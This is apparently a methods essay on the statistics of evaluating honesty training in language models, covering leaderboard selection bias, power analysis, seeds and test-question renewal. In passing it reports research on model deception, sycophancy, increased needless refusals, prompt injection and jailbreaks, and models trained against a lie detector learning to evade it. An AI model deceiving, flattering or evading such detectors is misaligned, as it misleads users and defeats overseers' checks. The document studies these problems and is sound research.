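To see whether a higher leaderboard position brought more honesty elsewhere, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from the deception project and four from a project on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. They ranked only methods that had improved on every benchmark and passed the capability checks. Each method went through 100 audits of three turns. Lower scores are better:

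| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The lowest-ranked deception method made the model significantly more dishonest than no training did, despite a small gain on MASK. Audit scores were much better in the middle of the leaderboard than at the bottom, but the winner scored slightly worse than the middle.

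The difference between the middle method and the winner is within the margin of error. They scored 5.42 and 5.65, each with a 95% margin of just over 0.6, so the margin on the difference is about 0.9. The winner could be anywhere from 0.7 points less dishonest than the middle method to 1.1 points more. Even so, given the audit results, the upper half of the leaderboard is unlikely to have brought another improvement as large as the 2.1 points between the untrained model and the middle method.

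Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The MASK subsets may have a ceiling. Once a method does well enough on them, further gains there may not correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The model may have a floor. Gemma-2-2B is small and each method had only about 30 minutes of training, so the middle method may already be close to the most honest behaviour possible under these limits.
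- The returns may be logarithmic. If each equal step in audit score takes a proportionally larger gain on the benchmarks, steady progress looks flat on an ordinary scale.

Selection noise is another explanation. The winner's MASK score is the highest of 163, so it is likely too high, while a mid-ranked method's score has no such bias. The true gap between the two is therefore smaller than the gap on the leaderboard, and the audit would show less improvement for that reason alone. By the rough calculation above, though, luck accounts for at most 6% to 10% of the gap. Luck alone could explain the flat audit scores only if the whole upper half of the leaderboard lay within about that range.

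Adaptive fitting could have a larger effect. Five agents spent up to two days changing their methods in response to MASK scores, and all three subsets come from one benchmark with one definition of a lie, so the later methods may have become better at MASK in particular. This is close to the ceiling that Chen and colleagues propose, but the search would cause it as well as the questions.

Their experiments on other failures show how strong such fitting can be. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark as its target. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not used, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, but on a third it closed 69.4%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. All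 three made large gains on their own benchmark, but on the others their winners differed from the untrained model by an average of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A team could help separate these explanations by rescoring the middle and winning methods on the 500 MASK items that Ren and colleagues hold back. If the winner's lead shrank, at least part of it came from luck or from fitting the original questions. If the lead stayed the same and the audit scores remained flat, a limit of the benchmark or the model would be more likely. The team could also retrain both methods with several seeds, because a lucky seed could have helped the winner on every test of the same weights.

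### Winners that barely pass the checks

To win, a method had to preserve the model's general abilities. It failed this check only if the whole 95% interval for its score on a capability test lay below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, failing required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning deception method lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points and still passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that nothing changed.

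Repeated scoring weakens such a check further. Suppose many methods increase honesty by reducing some other quality, and several of them are close to the limit. Some will pass because of a lucky score, so choosing the passing method with the largest honesty gain is likely to select one that passed by luck.

Two larger searches by Chen and colleagues tried to reduce ten failures at once, including deception, in the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One check scored how often each submission needlessly refused requests, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared it with the untrained model. A submission failed if the lower end of the interval around its average score was above the upper end of the untrained model's interval. The winning GLM model's lower end was 1.024, exactly at the limit, and the winning Qwen model passed by 0.001. Both winners' average scores were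 above the limit, so they probably needlessly refuse slightly more often than the untrained models. In both searches, every submission with a higher safety score than the winner failed the refusal check.

The increases in refusals were tiny here, but the same process could allow a more serious loss in an honesty project that checks accuracy or evasiveness on a few hundred questions. Repeating these checks on the winner with fresh questions, as well as remeasuring its lie rate, would reveal such a loss.

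### Thirty rounds of tuning in A3

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an AI agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates similar test cases and then trains the bad behaviour out of a model. One target was a form of sycophancy in which the model gives a correct answer, then gives in when the user wrongly objects. They also use matching harmless cases, in which the user's objection is right, to check that the model hasn't simply become stubborn.

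The agent grouped its test cases into "hypotheses", each describing one way to provoke the behaviour. It set aside some cases for validation and reserved a few whole hypotheses to test unfamiliar situations. It then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 times, changing settings such as the learning rate and the mix of training data after looking at all earlier results. Zhang, Sleight and Benton picked the runs for which no other run had both fewer failures and fewer false alarms on the validation set. They then reported how those runs did on the reserved hypotheses.

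This separation matters because the validation scores had guided all 30 runs. The reported data-generation numbers imply about 200 to 240 sycophancy cases for validation. At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the best of 30 equally good runs would appear as much as 3 points better than it is. A run with a true failure rate of 8% could therefore appear to meet the target of less than 5%.

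One run failed on 5.3% of the reserved cases, with 1.1% false alarms. With only about 100 to 120 such cases, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the true failure rate could be above or below the 5% target. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases came from just five or six hypotheses, and cases from the same hypothesis are alike. In a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the failure rate fell by a little over 2 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with this many cases.

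An established sycophancy benchmark gives much stronger evidence. The failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 2.5 points. The fall is more than seven times its standard error, and the benchmark's scores did not guide the tuning, so selection luck can't plausibly explain the result. The failure rate was still 42%, compared with about 5% on the cases the agent wrote itself, which also shows how much a score depends on who wrote the questions.

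The evidence that the model kept its other abilities is weaker. Zhang, Sleight and Benton wanted capability scores to fall by no more than 1 point. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy went from 52.9% to 52.4%, but each figure has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a loss of several points is still possible. The search also used capability scores to choose settings, so selection affects these scores too.

A3 beat a simpler method that mixed the training data at random, but the comparison was uneven. The simpler method tried five data mixes with one set of hand-tuned settings, while A3 had 30 attempts and could learn from each one.

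### A lie-detection contest with a hidden test

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a contest to build detectors that could tell a language model's lies from its honest answers. It offered $50,000 in prizes and ran for about a month. In the black-box track, detectors could only read conversations and talk to the suspect model, with a smaller model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also read the suspect model's internal activations.

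Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The final ranking depended on other datasets, which the teams never saw. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group and one of the 19 competing teams, published an account of the contest before the final results came out. According to the account, two researchers and their coding agents built about 290 versions of their detectors and updated the leading version whenever a result looked informative. The team's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) rose from 0.71 in the first week to 0.87 after two weeks and 26 submissions, and to 0.89 after three weeks.

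Other teams' scores also influenced the work, even one that didn't count in the end. EleutherAI decided to concentrate on black-box methods because another team's black-box detector scored 0.90 in the first week. The organisers later disqualified that detector for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

After three weeks, the organisers switched the ranking to AUROC, here the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the contest, but a team from Groningen called SAIN overtook it on the last day after a rapid series of small improvements:

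| Track | EleutherAI | SAIN |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.945 | about 0.97 |
| Black-box | 0.926 | about 0.95 |

Each validation score averaged results on Iris and Notus for three families of suspect model. If each of these six sets had 400 answers, half of them lies, a score near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.006. EleutherAI was therefore right to distrust differences of a few thousandths. But even the best of 50 equally good submissions would gain less than about 0.014 from chance. SAIN led by about 0.025, so its detectors were probably better on these datasets.

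Better performance on these datasets may not carry over to others. The organisers' black-box judge had an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris, so half of the average could barely improve, and Notus largely decided the ranking. EleutherAI found that simple detectors based on the suspect model's activations often did well on the practice data but fell to chance on the leaderboard. In a later check, all five of the simple detectors it tested were significantly worse than chance on at least one other dataset, meaning they tended to rate lies as more honest than the truth.

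A black-box detector can also score well without finding any sign of lying in the replies. EleutherAI collected 60 questions that a model could always answer and 60 that it never could, and paired every question with the same reply denying that the model knew the answer. Three judge models distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. New questions of the same kind would not expose this shortcut, because it would work on those too.

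The final test used ten hidden datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) scores its own detectors on eight of them and compares the results with the 30 published entries. A fairly simple detector averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth, so at most four entries scored higher on these datasets. The two leading teams, SAIN and EleutherAI, had each entered both tracks and scored above 0.92 on validation in both. They could hold all four of the top places or none of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the validation ranking held on the final test.

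The hidden datasets contained other kinds of lies and may have been harder, so the lower scores on them don't measure inflation either. The public and private parts of a Kaggle test set, by contrast, usually come from a random split of the same data. To measure inflation, the organisers could have kept back some answers from Iris and Notus and scored every final detector on those as well.

*The Geometry of Lies* also shows that good statistics within one dataset cannot establish that a detector will work on other models and other kinds of lies. The researchers fixed six tests in advance and corrected for multiple testing. One of their detectors, which contrasts a model's activations under different personas, reached an AUROC of 0.977 on lies from prompts that they had used nowhere else in the work. Sealing those prompts and correcting the p-values protected this result against chance. On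 the eight contest datasets, however, the same detector averaged 0.705, which would have placed it 11th. The more complex detector they had selected as their main one averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th.

Overestimating how many lies a detector catches can do harm if a team uses the detector to reward honesty in training. When Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, one of the algorithms they tested, the models could learn to evade a detector that caught too few lies, unless a strong penalty kept them close to their starting point. A team that picks the top detector on a reused leaderboard will tend to overestimate how many lies the detector catches, and may start training with one that catches too few.

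### What four papers report

To judge the effect of repeated scoring, a reader needs to know how many times the researchers trained each recipe, how they chose the result they report, and which data they held out. The table below shows what four papers on honesty or closely related skills report on these points. The last row covers work by Fu and colleagues on teaching a model to judge whether it can answer a question.

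| Paper | Repeated training | How the reported result was chosen | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, deception | One seed named for the winning recipe, three for each human proposal | Best of 163 methods on MASK, then best of the top three on DeceptionBench | DeceptionBench for the first comparison, Petri throughout |
| Zhang, Sleight and Benton, sycophancy | Not reported for fine-tuning | Best trade-offs among 30 runs on validation data | Reserved hypotheses and an outside benchmark |
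| Cundy and Gleave | At least two seeds | Results given for a range of settings | Held-out conversations |
| Fu and colleagues | Four runs of the first two stages, three of the third from one shared checkpoint | Averages over runs | 1,000 held-out questions |

Chen and colleagues explain exactly which scores influenced each choice, and they have a final test that nobody used for selection. But their write-up of the winning recipe names only one seed, 42, so the 82% doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the recipe again. Fu and colleagues report the spread over several runs.

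Repeated runs help only if researchers use them to measure variation. Zhang, Sleight and Benton also tested a version of A3 that gives the model examples in its prompt instead of training it. They ran each strategy five times, then pooled the runs and reported the best trade-offs. Reporting the best of the pooled results makes the winner's curse worse. The average and standard deviation of the five runs would have shown how reliable each strategy was.

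Researchers can also easily leave checkpoint selection within a run out of their papers. Chen and colleagues' winning recipe avoids this choice by training for one pass through the data and keeping the final weights. The best human proposal in the same project included saving several checkpoints and keeping the one whose answers contradicted each other least on a separate set of generated prompts. Its author expected this choice to matter more than any of the training settings. Chang and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing checkpoints in their mathematics and common-sense runs, but nobody has repeated their measurement for honesty training.

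## How many questions and training runs a comparison needs

The honesty papers discussed so far mostly trained each recipe once or a few times and scored it on a few hundred questions. Whether that is enough depends on how small a change the comparison needs to detect. A team with rough estimates of the variances described earlier can work this out before training anything, using a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

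### Questions for comparing two checkpoints

Let $v$ be the variance of the question-by-question difference between two models, so that the standard error of the paired difference is $\sqrt{v/n}$. At the 5% level, a measured change is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is $d$, the measured change scatters around $d$. It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.84 standard errors below $d$. The true change therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

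$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,v}{d^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. In the running example $v$ is 0.18:

| Change to detect | Questions, one comparison | Questions, five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 565 | 840 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 2,340 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 5,260 |

The last column applies a Bonferroni correction, which raises 1.96 to 2.58. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

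The same formula gives the smallest detectable change for a test of fixed size. With $v$ = 0.18, that is 5.9 points for 400 questions, 3.8 for MASK's 1,000 public items and 9.7 for DeceptionBench with one variant per scenario. On 400 questions, a measured change of 4.2 points is significant, but a true change of 4.2 points would give a significant result only half the time. Published figures don't always make this distinction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), for example, multiplies the standard error by 1.96 alone and calls the result the minimum detectable difference.

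A short pilot is enough to estimate $v$, which is the share of questions on which the two models get different grades, minus $d^2$. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) bases its power calculations on the same two quantities. In the running example, scoring the starting model twice gives 18% disagreement, which is slightly too low for planning because a real improvement concentrated in a few questions adds variance. If training lowers the risk of a lie from 90% to 10% on some of the tempting questions, a 5-point fall has a $v$ of about 0.22, and detecting it takes about 680 questions instead of 565.

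If the questions come in groups of $m$ related variants, the team must multiply $n$ by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between differences in the same group. Suppose a test has six variants per scenario and training produces the 6-point fall of the running example. If the change in risk is the same for all variants of a scenario, that change accounts for 0.044 of a total variance of 0.224, so $\rho$ is about 0.2 and the team needs about twice as many answers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested predictions of this kind on real results. On SWE-bench, the public results of a handful of earlier submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

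### What several answers per question buy

With $K$ answers per question from each model, $v$ becomes

$$v = \omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $\omega^2$ is how much the true change in risk varies between questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between answers to one question, 0.09 for each model in the running example. Only the second part shrinks as $K$ grows. For a 3-point fall concentrated in a few tempting questions, $\omega^2$ is 0.023:

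| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,770 | 1,770 |
| 2 | 990 | 1,970 |
| 4 | 590 | 2,380 |
| 10 | 360 | 3,580 |
| Unlimited | 200 | |

Collecting more answers per question lets a small benchmark match the precision of a larger one, but it takes more answers in total. This is worthwhile when new questions are scarce or expensive to write.

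On multiple-choice tests, a team can sometimes reach the last row without sampling. If the model answers without reasoning first, the team can score it by the probability it gives each option, as Miller recommends. This would work for the two-answer version of TruthfulQA but not for MASK, where a grader has to read a written answer.

Real projects have gained about as much from repeated answers as the formula suggests. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) calculated smallest detectable changes of 2.74, 1.93 and 1.36 points for one, two and four answers per question. Four answers halved the figure, so nearly all the variance in that comparison must have come from variation among answers to the same question. When Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7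 standard errors to 3.5.

When plenty of questions are available, the advice changes to using more questions rather than more answers per search result. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways of searching the web for answers and spent about 34 million tokens on each of several designs. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions and one answer per search result, and 1.54 points with 174 questions and five answers per result. When they counted money instead of tokens, including discounts for repeated text, they could no longer tell which of these designs was better value.

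Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a larger penalty for repetition. Asking each MMLU question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a planned split of the same budget. But that experiment estimated one model's accuracy, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of that variance, so repeated answers are less wasteful there.

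### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

All these numbers apply to two particular checkpoints. A company that wants to know whether one released model lies less than another needs no extra seeds, because its users will get exactly those weights. A claim that a recipe reduces lying also covers checkpoints that nobody has trained yet, so each training run counts as only one sample, however many questions the team asks.

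*A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) compared two kinds of training data on 48 test items. The advantage of one over the other was 14.6, 33.3 and 25.0 points with three different seeds. In a smaller comparison with other data, it was 16.7 points with one seed and −4.2 with another. Some of this spread is scoring noise, since each item is worth about 2 points. But as the paper points out, an interval calculated by resampling the items describes only the models already trained.

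A trend across several recipes can also be an artifact of using a single seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that, with one seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples, so more data seemed to help. With three new seeds, the average stayed between 0.040 and 0.041 at every size.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, accepts a single seed for quantities such as processing speed, where many measurements within one run can bound the error, but requires more than one for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. A fall in the lie rate is similar to a gain in accuracy, so it also needs more than one seed.

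### How many runs per recipe

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the lie rate between runs of one recipe. The average of $R$ runs has variance $s^2/R$, and the difference between two such averages has variance $2s^2/R$. The argument used for questions then gives

$$R = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs for each recipe:

| Change to detect | Runs each if $s$ is 5 points | Runs each if $s$ is 3 points |
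|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 6 |
| 3 points | 44 | 16 |
| 2 points | 99 | 36 |

The middle column matches Verma's projects, where $s$ was about 5 points. Verma warns that neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the error bar from a limited number of questions can be used as the standard deviation $s$.

The formula is too optimistic for small numbers of runs because it treats $s$ as known. A team has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs, and if those runs happen to agree closely, an ordinary difference will look significant. Student's t distribution corrects for this with larger multipliers. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses 4.30 instead of 1.96 for a 95% interval around the mean of three runs.

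For comparing two recipes, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which lets each recipe have its own spread. With $R$ runs each and estimated standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom:

$$\nu \approx \frac{(R-1)\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)^2}{s_1^4+s_2^4}$$

With three runs per recipe, $\nu$ is 4 if the two spreads are equal and close to 2 if one recipe varies far more than the other, so the multiplier is between 2.78 and 4.30.

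The correction matters little for large experiments. If $s$ and $d$ are both 5 points, it raises the number of runs from 16 to 17. But if $s$ is 3 points and the team wants to detect a 6-point fall, the simple formula gives four runs per recipe. Four runs would give a power of only about 65%, and the team needs six to exceed 80%.

A poor estimate of $s$ can make the planned number of runs far too small or far too large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. But their three runs were consistent with values of $s$ from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and over that range the required number goes from 3 runs per recipe to about 400.

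Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran 20 seeds per task in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks. The average half-width of their 95% intervals shrank from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the three runs happened to agree, which no one could have known from those three runs alone.

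*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Even then, the true $s$ could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The small model in Chen and colleagues' deception project trained in about half an hour, so ten runs would take about five hours on one processor. For a large model, the pilot may take more computing time than the rest of the project.

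A recipe whose results vary less between seeds needs fewer runs. In one of Verma's projects, the standard deviation between seeds was about a third as large with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, which cut the required runs from 56 to about 7. But the 4-bit comparison only supports a claim about the 4-bit version.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team trains each of two recipes $R$ times, and every resulting model answers the same $n$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the measured difference between the recipes is

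$$\text{Var} = \frac{2s^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{R\,n\,K}$$

The first term comes from variation between seeds and doesn't depend on $n$. With $s$ = 3 points and one run per recipe, it keeps the standard error above 4.2 points, so changes smaller than about 8 points would usually go undetected even with a million questions. The first term disappears if the claim is about two specific checkpoints rather than the recipes.

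Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used a similar formula to compare two small networks that learned to find objects on a map. The formula has an extra term for maps that suit some runs better than others. Detecting a 5-point gap on a fixed set of 64 maps would take 43 pairs of runs, and scoring every run three times would reduce that only to 36. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 pairs of runs on the fixed maps, but 178 if the result had to hold for new maps. Adding maps would have been far more efficient than adding runs.

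To see how a budget might divide, suppose a training run costs $20, a new question costs $2 to write and check, and a graded answer costs 1 cent. These prices are invented. With $1,000, a team that expects the 6-point fall of the running example could choose any of these designs:

| Runs per recipe | Questions | Answers per question | Standard error | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
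| 1 | 475 | 1 | 4.8 points | 13.4 points |
| 5 | 380 | 1 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 270 | 1 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 245 | 2 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 15 | 170 | 1 | 2.1 points | 6.0 points |

The single-run design has the most questions and by far the worst precision. It also gives no estimate of $s$, so the team couldn't calculate this standard error from its own data. The last column uses the simple multiplier of 2.8, and the small-sample correction would raise the figure for five runs more than the figures for ten or fifteen.

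Anything from 8 to 15 runs works about equally well here, so the team doesn't need to find the exact optimum. A good rule is to divide the money between runs and questions in proportion to the square root of variance times price:

$$\frac{\text{spending on runs}}{\text{spending on questions}} = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\,c_R}{\omega^2\,c_Q}}$$

where $c_R$ is the price of one run of each recipe, $40 here, and $c_Q$ is the price of a question. The ratio comes to 0.9, so a little under half the money should go on training. If the team already has 400 good questions, $c_Q$ is close to zero and nearly all the money should.

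The formula leaves out systematic grader errors. More questions don't reduce them, and neither do more runs if the grader reacts to a style that the recipe always produces. Part of the budget therefore has to go to labeling answers by hand.

### When lies are rare

The normal approximation behind these formulas fails when a model almost never lies. If it tells no lies on 400 questions, the usual standard error is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. The right calculation starts from the chance of seeing no lies at a true rate of $p$, which is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

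$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as a 95% upper limit, known as the rule of three. For 400 questions, the limit is 0.75%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the rule when none of 1,000 answers from an untrained model contained reasoning in Greek, which put the true rate below 0.3%.

When a test finds only a few lies, a team should use an exact interval, which contains every true rate consistent with the observed count under the binomial distribution. Two lies on 400 questions give a measured rate of 0.5%. The ordinary formula gives a 95% interval of −0.2% to 1.2%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact interval is 0.06% to 1.8%.

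Rare lies also make comparisons harder. Suppose the old model lied on four of 400 questions and the new one on none. If training had changed nothing, each of the four differences would be equally likely to go either way, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. A result needs at least six differences in the same direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rate fell from 1% to zero, a team would need about 790 questions to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

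Ten answers to each of 400 questions don't lower the limit to 3/4,000, because the team has still sampled only 400 questions. The model may lie reliably on a rare kind of question that the test leaves out. The rule applies to training runs too. If ten runs of a recipe all turn out well, the exact upper limit on the failure rate of future runs is still 26%.

When lies are rare, most of the answers the grader flags may be false alarms, but a person can check them all. Missed lies are harder to handle. If the grader misses 15% of lies, finding none on 400 questions puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on the true rate, instead of 0.75%. Kaplan points to work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI grader when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

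### When the budget is too small

Many teams won't be able to reach the numbers in these tables, but they can still report a useful result if they give an interval and the smallest change their experiment could reliably detect. Suppose a 400-question comparison of two checkpoints finds a 3-point fall with a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 1.2, and the smallest detectable change is 5.9 points. Training may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. Reporting only "no significant change" would hide the possibility that it helped a good deal.

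*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests dividing the number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. For the 3-point fall, this ratio is 400/1,570, or about 0.25. A ratio below 1 means that a test of this size would often miss a real change as large as the one observed. It doesn't show that the models are equal or invalidate a significant result. For example, a measured fall of 4.5 points on 400 questions would be significant, even though the ratio would be only 0.57.

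The smallest detectable change reported for a claim about a recipe has to account for variation between seeds. With three runs per recipe and a standard deviation between seeds of $s$ = 3 points, it is about 9 points even with unlimited questions. A team with one run per recipe can't calculate this limit, but it can restrict its claim to the two checkpoints it trained and report an interval over questions.

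Published confidence intervals are often too narrow. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

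## Replacing test questions while keeping rounds comparable

Once a team suspects that its models have adapted to the test, it needs new questions, and these may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose the round 4 model lies on 24% of the old questions and the round 5 model lies on 28% of the new ones. Training may have made the model less honest, or the new questions may elicit more lies from every model. To tell which, the team has to run the same models on both sets, keep some of the old questions in the new set, or produce both sets by the same random process.

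### Scoring old checkpoints on the new questions

The simplest solution is to keep every round's checkpoint and score all of them on the new set, with the same grader and settings. The new set alone then gives a score for every round at the same difficulty, and every comparison between rounds is paired. With LoRA, a checkpoint is only a small adapter file, so ten of them take up little disk space. Scoring ten checkpoints once on 400 questions requires 4,000 answers, which cost $40 at the 1 cent per answer assumed earlier.

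A new grader can make scores incomparable even if no question changes. FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's long answers stick to a supplied document. For its second version, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the grading models, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

Editing the reference answers has a similar effect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, partly by replacing exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges. This step left the 1,073 questions unchanged but raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, an increase that may be at least as large as the gain from a round of honesty training.

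A grader's version number should therefore cover the grading model, its prompt and the reference answers. The team should also save every raw answer so that it can run a new grader over the answers from all rounds, including rounds whose models no longer exist. Before deleting a checkpoint, the team can run it on all the sealed questions and store the answers ungraded. The questions stay sealed because nobody has seen a score.

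### Separating adaptation from difficulty

Suppose a team scores its starting and final models on both sets and gets these lie rates:

| | Old questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Final model | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Fall | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |

The final model lies 9 points more often on the new questions. The starting model, which nobody tuned on either set, lies 4 points more often on them, so 4 of the 9 points reflect difficulty. The other 5 points are improvement on the old questions that did not carry over. With $S$ for the starting model's lie rate and $F$ for the final model's,

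$$A = (S_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{old}}) - (S_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{new}})$$

Each bracket is a paired difference, and the two sets contain different questions, so their variances add. A 95% interval is

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}}}}$$

where $v$ is again the variance of the question-by-question difference. If lies vary between questions as in the running example, $v$ is about 0.28 on the old set and 0.25 on the new one. With 400 questions in each, the interval for the 5 points runs from −2 to 12. The 10-point fall on the new questions has an interval from 5 to 15. The team can be confident that the model lies less, but not that the old set exaggerated the improvement.

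Ten answers per question would narrow the interval for $A$ to 0.6–9.4 points. With one answer per question, the team would need about 1,650 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

The result also depends on which old score the team uses, because the 15% recorded during the project includes the lucky answers that helped the checkpoint win. If the team scores the final model again on the old questions, that luck disappears, and $A$ measures only how well the model fits those particular questions. The new questions must also be the same kind as the old ones. If the old set is mostly about company figures and the new one mostly about health, a real improvement on company figures would look like adaptation.

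The calculation assumes that a harder set adds the same number of percentage points to every model's lie rate. The team could instead compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, the fall is 0.89 on the old questions and 0.49 on the new ones, so 55% of the improvement carried over instead of 67%. Both scales show some loss here, but they can lead to different conclusions. If the new questions were much easier and the lie rate on them fell from 10% to 4.4%, the team would see a fall of 5.6 points, compared with 15 on the old questions, and might suspect severe overfitting even though the two falls are the same in log-odds.

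*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that log-odds are a natural scale for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but not necessarily the correct one. A team should choose the scale before it sees the scores. It should also aim for new questions that are about as hard as the old ones, because the choice of scale then matters much less.

### Anchor questions and how they wear out

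Sometimes the old checkpoints are no longer available, often because a provider has withdrawn a model that the team could only access online. The team can then keep some old questions, called anchor questions, in the new test.

Suppose the deleted round 4 model lied on 30% of 100 anchor questions. The round 5 model lies on 24% of the anchors and 27% of 300 new questions. Because the round 5 model lies 3 points more often on the new questions, the team estimates that the round 4 model would have lied on about 33% of them. This assumes that the anchors still measure lying as they did in round 4 and that the 3-point gap would have been the same for the round 4 model.

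All the evidence for the 6-point improvement comes from the anchors, so the standard error of the improvement is √(0.224/100), or 4.7 points, however many new questions the team adds. The new questions are useful for comparing later rounds with round 5.

Anchors become less reliable with reuse, and the team has used them longest. In the table above, suppose the starting model was no longer available and the team used the old questions as anchors. The team would see only that the final model lies on 15% of the anchors and 24% of the new questions. It would attribute the entire 9-point gap to a difference in difficulty and report the full 15-point gain. It would therefore mistake adaptation to the anchors for a difference in difficulty, which is the error the new questions were meant to reveal.

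A team can check whether individual anchors have changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests whether a question behaves differently in translation after the overall difference between languages is removed. Its anchors are the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. A similar check between rounds would find a question that leaked into the training data, but it would miss adaptation that lowered the lie rate equally on all anchors, because no single anchor would stand out.

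The safest anchor questions are those whose results no one has used to make a decision. A team can set aside 100 or 200 questions at the start, score every checkpoint on them, and not look at the results until it changes the test.

### Anchor models and item response theory

Outside models can also serve as anchors. If several fixed, downloadable models have lying rates about 4 points higher on the new set than on the old one, the new set is probably about 4 points harder. These models remain usable in later rounds because the team's training never changes them.

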